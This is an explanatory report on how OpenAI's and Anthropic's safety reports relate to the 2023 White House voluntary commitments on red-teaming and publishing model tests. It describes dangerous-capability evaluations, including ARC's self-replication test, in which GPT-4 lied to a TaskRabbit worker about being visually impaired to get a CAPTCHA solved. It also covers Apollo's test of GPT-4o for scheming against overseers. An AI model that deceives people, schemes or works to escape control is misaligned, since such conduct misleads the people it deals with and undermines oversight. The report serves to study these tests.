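# How AI developers' system cards cited the 2023 White House commitments on safety testing

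## What the 2023 commitments asked companies to test and publish

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House about the safety, security and trustworthiness of their products. In two of them, the companies promised to test their most powerful new models for dangerous abilities and to publish reports on what they found. Nine more companies joined over the following year. Several developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, have since cited the commitments in the safety reports that accompany new models, sometimes as a source for the list of risks they tested and sometimes as a reason for publishing the report. Whether the commitments caused the tests depends partly on what the companies had promised, and the wording gave them wide discretion.

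### System cards and red-teaming

Safety reports of this kind go by more than one name. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes system cards as accounts of the properties and risks of AI systems, and notes that frontier companies use the term for the reports they publish with new releases. "Model card" is the older term. Strictly, the model is only the trained network, while the system also includes what the company builds around it, such as filters and tools. In practice, the paper notes, model cards often cover the wider system, and system cards often cover only the model. Some developers put the same material in a chapter of a longer technical report. Under any of these names, readers can expect an account of what the model does well, where it fails and how the developer tested it for safety.

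Red-teaming is testing a model by deliberately trying to make it do harmful or unintended things. For example, a microbiologist might ask a chatbot how to grow a dangerous pathogen, rewording the request each time the model refuses. A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether a model could do something that enables large-scale harm, even if it would normally refuse. The developer might therefore put a fixed set of virology questions to a version that has not been trained to refuse. The two overlap, and the July 2023 text treats red-teaming as one kind of safety and capability evaluation.

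The text of the commitments does not define red-teaming. Three months later, the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", usually done by dedicated teams using adversarial methods. This definition covers testing for racist output as well as testing for help with nerve agents. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, surveyed recent industry cases and the research literature and found that the practice varied in its purpose (often vague), in what was tested, in the people, resources and methods used, and in the decisions that followed from the results. They accept red-teaming as a useful umbrella idea, but think that offering it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". A promise to red-team leaves open who will do the testing, for how long, on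 which version of the model, and what result would be cause for concern. OpenAI had already been using outside red-teamers since it launched DALL-E 2, an image generator, in 2022, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025).

### The first and sixth commitments

The White House's July text, *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, groups the eight commitments under safety, security and trust. Six of them mostly concern things other than testing: sharing information about risks, guarding unreleased models against theft, paying outsiders to report flaws, marking AI-generated audio and images, researching societal risks, and building AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change.

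In the first commitment the companies promised internal and external red-teaming "in areas including misuse, societal risks, and national security concerns". They would develop a detailed red-teaming regime for every major public release of a new model within scope, and would draw on independent experts in doing so. In designing the regime they would give "significant attention" to five listed risk areas:

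- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as a model lowering the barriers to making, obtaining or using a weapon;
- cyber capabilities, such as help with finding software vulnerabilities and exploiting them;
- the effects of tool use and of interaction between systems, up to and including control of physical systems;
- the ability of a model to copy itself, or "self-replicate";
- societal risks, such as bias and discrimination.

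The companies promised to give each area significant attention while designing a testing regime. On a literal reading, a company could think hard about self-replication, decide that its model is nowhere near capable of it, run no test, and still have kept the promise. The objection that attention is hardly significant if it never leads to a test seems fair, but the wording is consistent with both readings.

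The July 2023 list names chemical, biological and radiological risks but omits nuclear ones. People who work on weapons of mass destruction usually group all four as CBRN, and the White House used the full phrase in its executive order that October. The omission is easy to miss. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) summarizes the first commitment as covering nuclear threats too. Nuclear weapons plainly fall under the "national security concerns" of the opening line, but a developer that reports nuclear tests has either added to the July list or worked from a different one, which gives a small clue to where its test plan came from.

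In the sixth commitment, the companies promised to publish reports for "all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include the safety evaluations the company conducted, limitations that affect how people should use the model, a discussion of effects on fairness and bias, and the results of the adversarial testing that informed the decision to deploy. Companies should report evaluations of dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", since a detailed account of how a model helped a tester towards a toxin would itself be hazardous. Each company therefore judges for itself how much to withhold. And because the commitment is to report the evaluations a company has conducted, one that does little testing can still comply with a short report.

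Besides omitting nuclear risk, the commitments name no specific test and set no level of dangerous ability at which a company must hold back a release. They set no deadline for the report relative to the launch, assign nobody to check compliance, and include no penalty for a company that does nothing. Wang and colleagues regard the lack of a monitoring mechanism as a key design flaw. To score the signatories, they had to break the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, including three for red-teaming and seven for public reporting, because the original wording gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough. Two of them then independently scored 16 companies on all 30 indicators and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%. They name the ambiguous wording as a core source of the disagreements, along with the uneven detail of the companies' own documents.

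The July text describes the evaluation of models as "an open area of scientific inquiry", and if the government had required a particular test in mid-2023, it might have locked in an immature method for years. That is a good reason to leave out specific tests, and perhaps thresholds, but it doesn't explain why the text sets no deadline and appoints no one to check.

### Signatories and scope

Sixteen companies signed the commitments in three rounds. The first seven, announced on 21 July 2023, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. AGORA's archive of AI governance documents holds a copy of that announcement, *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). On 12 September 2023 the White House announced eight more: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple signed in July 2024, according to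 the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment* (2024).

Where the commitments mention particular models, a scope clause limits them to models above a certain level of power, which the White House changed between the first round and the second. In July the clause covered only "generative models that are overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". Its examples of that frontier were the leading models of the day, including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude 2 and Google's PaLM 2. The companies had therefore made no promises about testing the products they were already selling. Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a law firm's note to clients, describes the commitments as forward-looking for this reason. CNAS (2023), a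 Washington think tank, added that future models no more capable than GPT-4 would also be exempt, as would systems built for one narrow purpose, however dangerous.

The second-round text, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers models "more powerful than the current most advanced model produced by the company", whereas the July text set the threshold at the industry's frontier. A likely reason for the change is that few of the eight new signatories had much prospect of overtaking GPT-4, so the July clause would have required almost nothing of them. The second-round text also softens the first commitment by requiring companies to give attention to the five risk areas only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". This makes sense for a firm like Adobe, but it also leaves one more judgement to each signatory.

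Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3 Haiku, the largest and smallest of a family of three models that Anthropic announced in March 2024, show how the clauses work. In Anthropic's published benchmark results, Opus scored above GPT-4 on most of the usual tests and Haiku scored below it. If GPT-4 is the threshold for the July clause, Opus is therefore in scope and Haiku is not. If "current" instead means the frontier at the time of the announcement, Haiku is still out of scope, but the case for Opus is closer because it had to beat the best models of March 2024 and not just those of July 2023.

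The September clause compares a new model with Anthropic's own best model. Opus is clearly covered, since it was a large step up from the Claude 2 generation. If Opus already counts as the company's most advanced model, Haiku falls well short of it and isn't covered. If the comparison is with the previous generation, Haiku comes close enough that the answer depends on what "overall more powerful" means, and neither version of the commitments gives a measure of power, such as a benchmark score or an amount of computing. Comparing Haiku with Opus seems the better reading, because Anthropic had plainly produced Opus by the time it released Haiku. On that reading, both clauses cover only the strongest model when a company launches a family of models, though a small and cheap model may well end up with more users.

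Anthropic had signed in July, and the September document leaves open whether the new clause replaced the old one for the first seven companies. For a company at the head of the industry, the two clauses will usually cover the same models. For a company behind the leaders, the September clause is stricter because it covers each new best model the company makes, even one that rivals surpassed long before. The September clause is laxer in one case, because it compares a new model with those the company has *produced*, whereas the July clause compares it with *released* models. A company with a stronger unreleased model could therefore release the best model on the market, and the September clause, read literally, would not cover it.

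### The reporting rule in Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, came closest to imposing a legal duty. Section 4.2 directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models", using the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. These are large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for example by making CBRN weapons easier for non-experts to build. Until the Secretary set a technical definition, the rule would apply to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone with a model's training records could therefore check whether the rule covered it, which the wording of the commitments did not allow.

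The order required companies to tell the government about their training plans, who held the finished models and how they protected them, and their red-teaming. Companies had to report the results of tests based on forthcoming guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency. Until that guidance existed, they had to hand over "the results of any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on certain subjects. Those subjects closely match the risk areas listed in the July 2023 commitments, except that the first is narrower and the last risk area on the July list has no counterpart.

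| Listed risk area in the commitments | Subject of reportable red-team results in section 4.2 |
|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological risks | Easier access to biological weapons for non-state actors |
| Cyber capabilities | Discovery of software vulnerabilities and development of exploits |
| System interaction and tool use | Use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events |
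| Self-replication | Self-replication or propagation |
| Societal risks | None |

The order required some developers to report, but its wording suggests that it did not require them to test. It covered the results of "any" testing a company "has conducted", so a company that had never tested its model for self-replication had no results to send. Nine months after the order, the government had only just released for public comment its guidelines on managing the misuse of such models, though one could argue that NIST's guidance would in time have created a duty to test along its lines. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, concludes that even while the order was in force, companies never had to perform specific evaluations or report the emergence of particular capabilities. The reports went to the government, and nothing in section 4.2 required a company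 to publish a system card or to include anything in one.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The commitments were separate from the order, and Wang and colleagues point out that the revocation did not undo them. In November 2023, 28 countries and the European Union affirmed in the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) that developers of the most capable AI bear "a particularly strong responsibility" for its safety, including through safety testing. The declaration did not place a duty on any company.

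The companies chose to sign the 2023 commitments and kept control over which tests to run and how much to disclose. "Mandate" is therefore a loose word for the commitments, since a mandate is enforceable and binds even those who would rather not comply. The White House called the July text "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended their promises to last until regulation on the same issues arrived.

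*Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, by the American law firm Kelley Drye, argues that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could enforce the commitments. A company that makes a public promise about safety and then ignores it may be deceiving its customers, which the law forbids. The commitments would then be binding in roughly the way advertising claims are. But the agency would have to show that a company had broken its word, and an outsider would struggle to prove that a company had failed to give "significant attention." The argument is stronger for the sixth commitment, since anyone can notice when a company releases a major model without a report.

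## What OpenAI and Anthropic tested before July 2023

By the time the companies signed the commitments, OpenAI had tested GPT-4 in all five listed risk areas, at least briefly, and Anthropic had spent six months testing whether its models could help with biological weapons. This work came before the commitments, so only what the two companies did beyond it could be an effect of them.

### Outside experts and GPT-4

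OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report*, released with the model in March 2023, includes a long system card. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and began recruiting outside experts the same month. More than 50 took part, from fields including education, healthcare, chemistry and nuclear risk. The card covers twelve risk areas, ranging from weapons and cyberattacks to everyday problems such as false statements and loss of privacy. OpenAI said it chose these areas mainly because of the risks people had seen in earlier models and the uses that interested customers. It did not give government policy as a main reason. The company also acknowledged that its way of finding testers probably favoured risks "top of mind in academic communities and at AI firms".

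The experts worked with unfinished versions of the model. One was GPT-4-early, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions but had given few safeguards. Others had some of the protections that went into the released version, GPT-4-launch. OpenAI's own staff ran adversarial tests on GPT-4-launch on 10 March 2023, days before the release. In the card's discussion of risks, "GPT-4" often refers to GPT-4-early. That is a sensible choice for judging what the model could do with few safeguards, but it leaves readers unsure which version some of the findings describe.

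The weapons tests covered nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical threats. Testers researched a set of questions with GPT-4 and with ordinary search engines, then compared how long the research took. GPT-4 was faster, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the main danger was the model's ability to produce public but hard-to-find information in a form that a non-expert can follow. But many answers were too vague to use, and longer ones were more likely to contain mistakes. The testers also could not get GPT-4 to design new biochemical substances.

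This comparison was an early, rough measurement of uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with the model than with other resources such as a search engine. OpenAI did not publish how many questions or testers the comparison involved, so nobody outside the company could repeat it on the next model to see whether the risk had grown.

OpenAI hired outside security specialists to test whether GPT-4 could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The model could explain some vulnerabilities if the code was short enough for it to read at once, but it did poorly at building working exploits. Other testers tried social engineering, or tricking people into giving away access. GPT-4 wrote realistic phishing emails when given background knowledge about a target, but it struggled to list targets. OpenAI judged that the model did not improve on existing tools for breaking into systems, though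 it might make some steps of an attack cheaper.

One tester connected GPT-4 to five tools, including a literature search, a molecule database and a program that plans chemical synthesis. The tester's task for the system was to find a chemical that was similar to a leukaemia drug and available from a supplier. The drug was a harmless stand-in for a dangerous chemical. The system succeeded, and the tester ordered one of the chemicals it had proposed. The supplier asked for a university or laboratory address, but the parcel arrived at the tester's home. OpenAI could not tell whether the supplier had knowingly made an exception for a researcher or had made a mistake.

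The work on bias produced mostly examples rather than measurements. For instance, some versions of GPT-4 gave hedged answers when a tester asked whether women should be allowed to vote. OpenAI did build automated tests for hate speech and advice on self-harm and crime, and used them to compare versions of the model during training.

### The autonomous replication test

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit whose evaluations team later became METR, tested GPT-4 for autonomous replication, a model's ability to copy itself, gain resources and keep running without human help. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, an interview about the work, Beth Barnes said that someone should check whether such systems are safe before companies build them, and certainly before the systems get access to the internet. Her team was concerned that a model might try to seize power on its own, while the weapons and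 cyber tests mostly addressed the risk that a person might use the model to do harm.

ARC put GPT-4 inside a simple program that let it run code, reason in writing and delegate work to copies of itself. The researchers then investigated whether this program, running on a rented cloud server with a small amount of money and an account for using a language model, could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself harder to shut down. They broke the problem into smaller tasks, such as running a phishing attack on a particular person, installing an open-source language model on a new server and hiding its traces on the old one. OpenAI reported that the versions ARC tested were ineffective at replicating, and concluded that the model was "probably not yet capable" of it.

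In one famous task, GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The researchers had told the model to reason out loud, and it reasoned that it should hide what it was and make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. The researchers had supplied the TaskRabbit account and explicitly suggested hiring a worker, according to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which corrects the common retelling of a machine scheming its way past an obstacle. The episode is good evidence that GPT-4 would lie to finish a task, but not that it could have planned the task itself.

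The test also had two limits that OpenAI disclosed. ARC could not fine-tune the model (train it further) on the tasks in question. ARC also never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems, and both improvements might have helped where earlier versions failed. OpenAI wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could reliably judge the released model, but it released the model without either step.

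ARC's team partly filled the gap in a report published after the commitments, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). The team tested four agents on 12 tasks related to replication. Each agent was a version of GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude inside a program that let it act. The report found it "highly unlikely" that casual users without access to fine-tuning could bring these models close to replicating, but it left the question about fine-tuning open. GPT-4-launch, which OpenAI had trained to be more helpful and less harmful, completed three more tasks than GPT-4-early, according to *ARC Evals new report*, a summary of the same work. The warning about the untested final version was therefore justified, even though the model was still well short of replicating.

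### Claude 2 and the biology project

Anthropic released Claude 2 on 11 July 2023, ten days before the White House announcement. The launch announcement, *Claude 2* (2023), gives one safety result. In an automated test on a large set of harmful prompts, with regular manual checks, Anthropic found Claude 2 twice as good as Claude 1.3 at giving harmless responses. The launch announcement doesn't give the underlying rates, so the improvement could be large or small. The test measured only how the model responds to harmful requests, not whether it has dangerous capabilities, and the launch announcement doesn't mention weapons, cyberattack or replication.

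Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023), published on 26 July, five days after the commitments, describes tests from the previous six months. The company had spent more than 150 hours with leading biosecurity experts, testing whether its model would give harmful biological information, such as how to design or acquire a biological weapon. The experts first worked out what information would be dangerous and how accurate it would have to be, then learned to get around the model's refusals. They used a private interface without the monitoring that Anthropic applies to its public products, so the results are closer to what the model could do than to what an ordinary customer would see.

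The experts found that the model sometimes produced accurate, detailed, expert-level knowledge. This was infrequent in most of the areas they studied, but not in all, and larger models seemed more capable. Anthropic thought that a model without safeguards could speed up someone's efforts to misuse biology, compared with internet access alone, and could help them do things they otherwise could not. It judged both effects to be small but growing fast, and worried that they could become a real danger within two to three years. Changes to training reduced the harmful answers, and filters made it harder to collect the series of expert answers that a weapon would require. Anthropic had already put these protections into its public model.

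Outsiders could check very little of this. Anthropic did not name the model the experts tested or publish any scores, saying the details were highly sensitive. It also had less evidence for its claim about speed than readers might expect, because it listed a comparison with a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run. OpenAI's testers had already made a similar but crude comparison with GPT-4.

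In the biology post, Anthropic wrote that it was "pleased to advocate for and join in" the commitments, and quoted the promise of internal and external security testing. It did not say the project resulted from that promise, and the project could not have, because it began around late January, six months before the post of 26 July. The commitments may have had more influence on when Anthropic published the post. Anthropic had released a model two weeks earlier without mentioning the biology work in the announcement, then described the work within days of promising to publish reports on such tests. But its chief executive had already raised the subject in testimony to the Senate, so the post might well have appeared that summer anyway.

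*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) reports that ARC also ran its replication test on Claude, as it did on GPT-4, before the wider release. The paper dates from May 2023, so the model must be earlier than Claude 2. Anthropic did not mention this test in either of its July posts.

### The list of dangerous capabilities from May 2023

Shevlane and colleagues also published a list of dangerous capabilities, two months before the White House published its own. The group of 21 included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC, and academics such as Yoshua Bengio. They wanted developers to test for extreme risks, such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misused it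 or that it pursued harmful aims itself.

They named nine capabilities, and three of them correspond fairly well to items on the White House list.

| Listed risk area | Nearest capability in Shevlane and colleagues | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological risks | Weapons acquisition | Covers weapons of any kind, including access to existing weapons systems |
| Cyber capabilities | Cyber-offense | Adds evading detection and planting subtle bugs, and leaves out defensive uses |
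| System interaction and tool use | None | Treated as a condition of testing: evaluate models with and without tools |
| Self-replication | Self-proliferation | Adds escaping from the developer's control, earning money and buying computing power |
| Societal risks | None | Outside the paper's focus on extreme harm; tests for bias already existed |

The other six capabilities are deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, long-horizon planning, AI development, and situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to tell whether it is being tested. None of them is on the White House list. Persuasion could count as a societal risk, but the White House's examples of those were bias and discrimination. Officials may have preferred dangers that government agencies already understood, such as biological weapons.

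The two documents agree more closely on publication. Shevlane and colleagues urged developers to consider reporting evaluation results to outsiders, but warned that some results could be hazardous because they might show others that a new weapon is possible. In the sixth commitment, companies likewise promised to publish, with an exception for dangerous details.

Their paper also gives a standard for judging the GPT-4 tests. They argued that good evaluations should bring out hidden abilities, for instance through fine-tuning, and ideally produce a score that researchers can track from one model to the next. ARC did not fine-tune the model for its replication test, and OpenAI published no scores for its weapons comparison. A later system card could therefore improve on GPT-4's while covering the same risk areas.

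### Where the White House list came from

The five listed areas look more like the GPT-4 system card than the list of nine capabilities. The card has a section on each area, and its section on tools is titled "Interactions with other systems", close to the commitments' "system interaction and tool use". The White House list could have been made by picking the risks most relevant to security, plus bias, from OpenAI's card. However, OpenAI's testers covered nuclear weapons and the July list left them out, which would be odd if the list was based on the card. Both documents may simply reflect the worries of the same small group of people. Shevlane and colleagues thank the participants of two events from February 2023, including a workshop on dangerous capability evaluations that an OpenAI employee helped organise.

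Officials and companies had been talking. CNAS's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) reproduces the White House announcement with comments. It records that the president and vice president met the heads of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI in May, and that the White House held another meeting, on cybersecurity, at the companies' request. The administration also consulted 20 other governments about the commitments. The announcement does not identify who drafted the text.

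Other accounts suggest that the companies negotiated the commitments with the White House. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* (2023), an Associated Press report from the day of the announcement, describes the safeguards as "brokered" by the administration. Anthropic wrote in *Red teaming and model evaluations* that it had "supported the inclusion of red teaming", which implies that it had some say over the text before it was final. OpenAI's *Moving AI governance forward* sets out the five areas in the same words as the White House, which shows that the two had settled on one text but not who wrote it.

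There is thus fairly good evidence that at least one company helped get red-teaming into the commitments, but only circumstantial evidence that any company helped choose the five areas. If companies shaped the list around risks they were already testing, a later system card that covers the same five areas is weak evidence that the commitments changed anything. It would be stronger evidence if officials chose the areas themselves, at least for a company that had not tested in those areas before.

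### Which listed areas already had a test

| Listed risk area | OpenAI, on GPT-4 | Anthropic, on Claude models |
|---|---|---|
| Biological, chemical and radiological risks | Expert testing and a comparison with search engines; also covered nuclear | Over 150 hours of expert testing, on biology only |
| Cyber capabilities | Outside experts on vulnerabilities and social engineering | None in its July 2023 posts |
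| System interaction and tool use | Chemical search and purchase with tools | None in its July 2023 posts |
| Self-replication | ARC's test, on versions before the final one | ARC's test, on a model before Claude 2 |
| Societal risks | Expert testing for bias; automated tests for hate speech | Automated test on harmful prompts |

The commitments introduced no new risk area for OpenAI. It agreed to repeat, for each stronger model, roughly the testing it had done once for GPT-4, which the scope clause excluded. Anthropic had more to add because, as of July 2023, it had not published any tests of cyber capabilities or tool use. It did expect that access to tools would make its models more capable in biology, and it planned to study models that use them.

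The White House included the capacity to control physical systems under tool use, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic described trying to have a model operate machinery or equipment. ARC came closest when it checked whether GPT-4 could hire people through TaskRabbit for simple jobs, including some physical ones that the person hired would have done.

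## OpenAI's GPT-4o system card

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model that works with text, speech and images, on 13 May 2024. It published the system card on 8 August and cited the White House commitments in the introduction as a reason for publishing. The tests for dangerous capabilities came from OpenAI's own safety framework, which it wrote in December 2023.

### The reference to the White House

The introduction to OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) mentions the commitments in one sentence. OpenAI says it is sharing the card "consistent with our voluntary commitments to the White House" and that the card "includes our Preparedness Framework evaluations". OpenAI therefore gave the commitments as a reason for sharing the results, but attributed the evaluations to its Preparedness Framework.

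The GPT-4o system card has the contents required by the sixth White House commitment, which covers public reports. But OpenAI had published system cards for DALL-E 2 and GPT-4 before it made the commitments, so it might well have published this one anyway. The phrase "consistent with" is also cautious, since a company can act consistently with a commitment that doesn't apply to the case at hand.

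It is unclear whether this promise applied to GPT-4o. The July 2023 scope clause covers only models "overall more powerful" than the industry frontier, and OpenAI described GPT-4o as matching GPT-4 Turbo, its existing model, on English text and code. GPT-4o was better in other languages and especially at vision and audio. It is in scope if "overall" includes audio input and output, but probably not if only text counts. OpenAI did not discuss the question in the card.

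### The framework behind the tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, dated 18 December 2023, is the company's policy on catastrophic risks, those that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage or kill or severely harm many people. It covers four risk categories: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. OpenAI called them the minimal set of "tripwires" for any catastrophe it could reasonably envision. The idea is that every plausible route to disaster would involve a dangerous level of at least one of the four, so monitoring all four should give a company warning.

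OpenAI rates a model low, medium, high or critical in each category, first without safeguards and then with them. The model's overall rating is its highest rating in any category. OpenAI promised not to release a model that still rates high after safeguards, and not to continue developing one that still rates critical.

| Framework category | What a medium rating requires | Nearest listed risk area |
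|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Skilled attackers become much more productive, for example by saving more than half their time | Cyber capabilities |
| CBRN | Experts get meaningfully better help in creating a known threat | Biological, chemical and radiological risks |
| Persuasion | The model's content is as persuasive as typical human writing | None |
| Model autonomy | The model reliably chains varied actions and acquires resources, or completes well-specified coding tasks in a simple setting | Self-replication |

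Persuasion is not on the White House list, but OpenAI included it because a very persuasive model could swing elections, extract secrets or help with scams. The White House list includes bias and tool use, which have no category in the framework, although OpenAI gives models tools in some of its tests. All four of the framework's categories have close counterparts in Shevlane and colleagues' May 2023 list of dangerous capabilities. Automated AI research, which OpenAI put under model autonomy, is also on the May list but not on the White House's. The framework therefore seems to draw more on that research than on the commitments.

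There is still an indirect link, because OpenAI describes the framework in its introduction as "one more way in which we are meeting" the July 2023 commitments. They may have given the company a reason to write the policy or to finish it sooner. OpenAI did not claim that the commitments determined the four categories, and explained its choice of categories entirely in terms of catastrophic risk.

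### Three low ratings and one medium

OpenAI tested GPT-4o's cybersecurity skills on 172 tasks from capture-the-flag competitions, in which players look for hidden text in a deliberately vulnerable system. GPT-4o had a standard set of hacking tools, ten attempts at each task and up to 30 rounds of tool use per attempt. It completed 19% of the tasks at high-school level, none at college level and 1% at professional level. It often started sensibly but failed to change strategy when its first idea didn't work. OpenAI rated the cybersecurity risk low.

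That rating is plausible, but the test does not quite match the threshold. A medium rating depends on how much time the model saves a skilled attacker, but OpenAI tested the model working alone. A model that solves few challenges by itself could still save an expert a lot of time. The framework's sample scorecard included comparisons of people working with and without AI help, but OpenAI reported no such comparison for cyberattacks with GPT-4o.

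For the biology test, OpenAI randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions with help from the internet, from GPT-4o, or from a special version of GPT-4o trained not to refuse. OpenAI wrote the questions and marking scheme with Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy experienced with dangerous biological agents, to cover the main stages of creating a biological threat, from the idea to the release. The test measured uplift much better than the comparison with search engines for GPT-4, because random assignment made the groups comparable and the special version showed what the model could do without its refusals. OpenAI gave the pass rates in a chart but did not state in the card's text how many people took part.

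GPT-4o also scored 69% on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, based on its most common answer from ten attempts. This score is hard to interpret without a human score for comparison. OpenAI again rated the risk low.

The card reports a deeper weapons test than OpenAI reported in 2023, but only for biological weapons. It has no comparable test for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, although the framework category includes them and GPT-4's testers had examined them.

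OpenAI tested GPT-4o's persuasiveness by measuring how far its articles and chatbot conversations shifted people's opinions on political topics, compared with articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was no more persuasive overall but did better in three of twelve cases, which OpenAI judged marginally enough for a medium risk rating. OpenAI tested the voice version on more than 3,800 people in US states without a competitive Senate race. GPT-4o's audio clips had 78% of the effect of human ones, and its spoken conversations had 65% of the effect of conversations with a person. A week later the effects had almost vanished. OpenAI rated the voice version low risk, so the model's medium ratings for persuasion and overall come from the text results.

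To test model autonomy, OpenAI set tasks that a model would need to master before it could copy itself or gain resources. One task gave GPT-4o access to a cloud computing account and required it to set up an open-source language model there. GPT-4o completed some of the steps but failed all 100 trials. The automatic grader wrongly passed a few attempts. In one, GPT-4o had started the right kind of web server but had never connected it to a language model, which OpenAI found only by checking manually.

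OpenAI also tested whether GPT-4o could do AI research and engineering. With 100 tries at each problem, the model solved 95% of the coding questions from OpenAI's own job interviews. It fixed 19% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in open-source software, on the first try, and failed all ten trials on machine-learning tasks from METR, formerly part of ARC. OpenAI rated autonomy low, on the grounds that the model failed to make progress towards escaping, improving itself or acquiring resources. There is a fairly good case for a medium rating if the framework is read literally, because a model can reach that level just by completing well-specified coding tasks in a simple setting, and many interview questions fit that description.

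### Red-teamers and outside assessors

More than 100 outside red-teamers tested GPT-4o between early March and late June 2024. They came from 29 countries and spoke 45 languages between them. OpenAI organised the work in four phases, with 10 people testing early versions in the first, 30 in the second, and 65 in each of the last two. In the final phase, testers held live conversations with the model through the iPhone app.

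The red-teamers mainly studied how speech added to existing risks. They could get the model to repeat false claims and invent conspiracy theories aloud, and some worried that an emotional voice would make these more convincing. During testing, the model also occasionally began to imitate the voice of the person it was talking to. OpenAI built a filter that ends the conversation if the model's voice changes. It also used the red-teamers' findings to create measurements. In one, GPT-4o refused to identify people by their voices in 98% of the cases where it should, up from 83% for an early version.

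The card deals most directly with societal risks in its tests of how GPT-4o handles different voices and questions about speakers. OpenAI tested the model on 27 English-speaking voices from many countries and found that it performed only marginally worse than on OpenAI's own preset voices. OpenAI also measured how well the model handled questions about a speaker's traits, such as intelligence or accent, and reported an improvement from 60% to 84%, whereas the GPT-4 card had mostly given examples of bias. OpenAI published two versions of the GPT-4o card with different figures for one of the basic safety tests. In the PDF, it reported that GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time in text and 93% in audio, but in the web version it reported 99% and 100%.

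Two outside organisations assessed the model's autonomy. METR ran a simple agent based on GPT-4o on 86 tasks in software, machine learning, cybersecurity, research and general computer use, and compared its performance with that of people working under various time limits. METR found no significant improvement over GPT-4. Apollo Research tested whether GPT-4o could scheme, which means gaming the people and systems that oversee it to reach a goal. GPT-4o was good at answering questions about what other people believe but weak at using that knowledge when it had to act. Apollo thought the model was unlikely to be capable of catastrophic scheming, though Apollo had made only a modest effort to bring out its full ability.

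OpenAI says it did this work with METR and Apollo after releasing the text version, so the work could not have influenced the decision to release it. Part of the red-teaming also took place after 13 May, but this matters less because OpenAI held back the voice features, which were still in a limited trial when the card came out.

### The missing scorecard

In the framework, OpenAI had promised a public, frequently updated scorecard rating each category before and after safeguards. When it launched GPT-4o, it said only that the model did not score above medium in any category. In late July it added a "Risk Scorecard" to the GPT-4o web page, but this gave only an overall rating of medium. *OpenAI Preparedness scorecard* (2024), an online post from early August, complained that the launch statement was less than the company had promised, and said of the new scorecard, "This is not what they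 committed to publish". It also quoted the sixth White House commitment, because OpenAI had still not explained how it had tested the model. The post said that being behind schedule would probably have been fine if the company had admitted it.

Five days later, OpenAI published the card with a rating for each category. The author welcomed it in an update but said it had rather little detail about the framework's tests. The card describes months of work, so the earlier complaint is very unlikely to have prompted it.

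The complaint was correct about the framework, since one overall rating is not a rating for each category. It is weaker as a charge of breaking the White House commitments, because the sixth commitment has no deadline. Still, people used the text version for almost three months before OpenAI published an account of its safety tests, so the promise to report did little to help anyone deciding in that period whether to rely on it. Wang and colleagues later assessed how well the 16 signatories had kept the commitments, and OpenAI nonetheless got the highest score, 83%.

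### Earlier statements and cards

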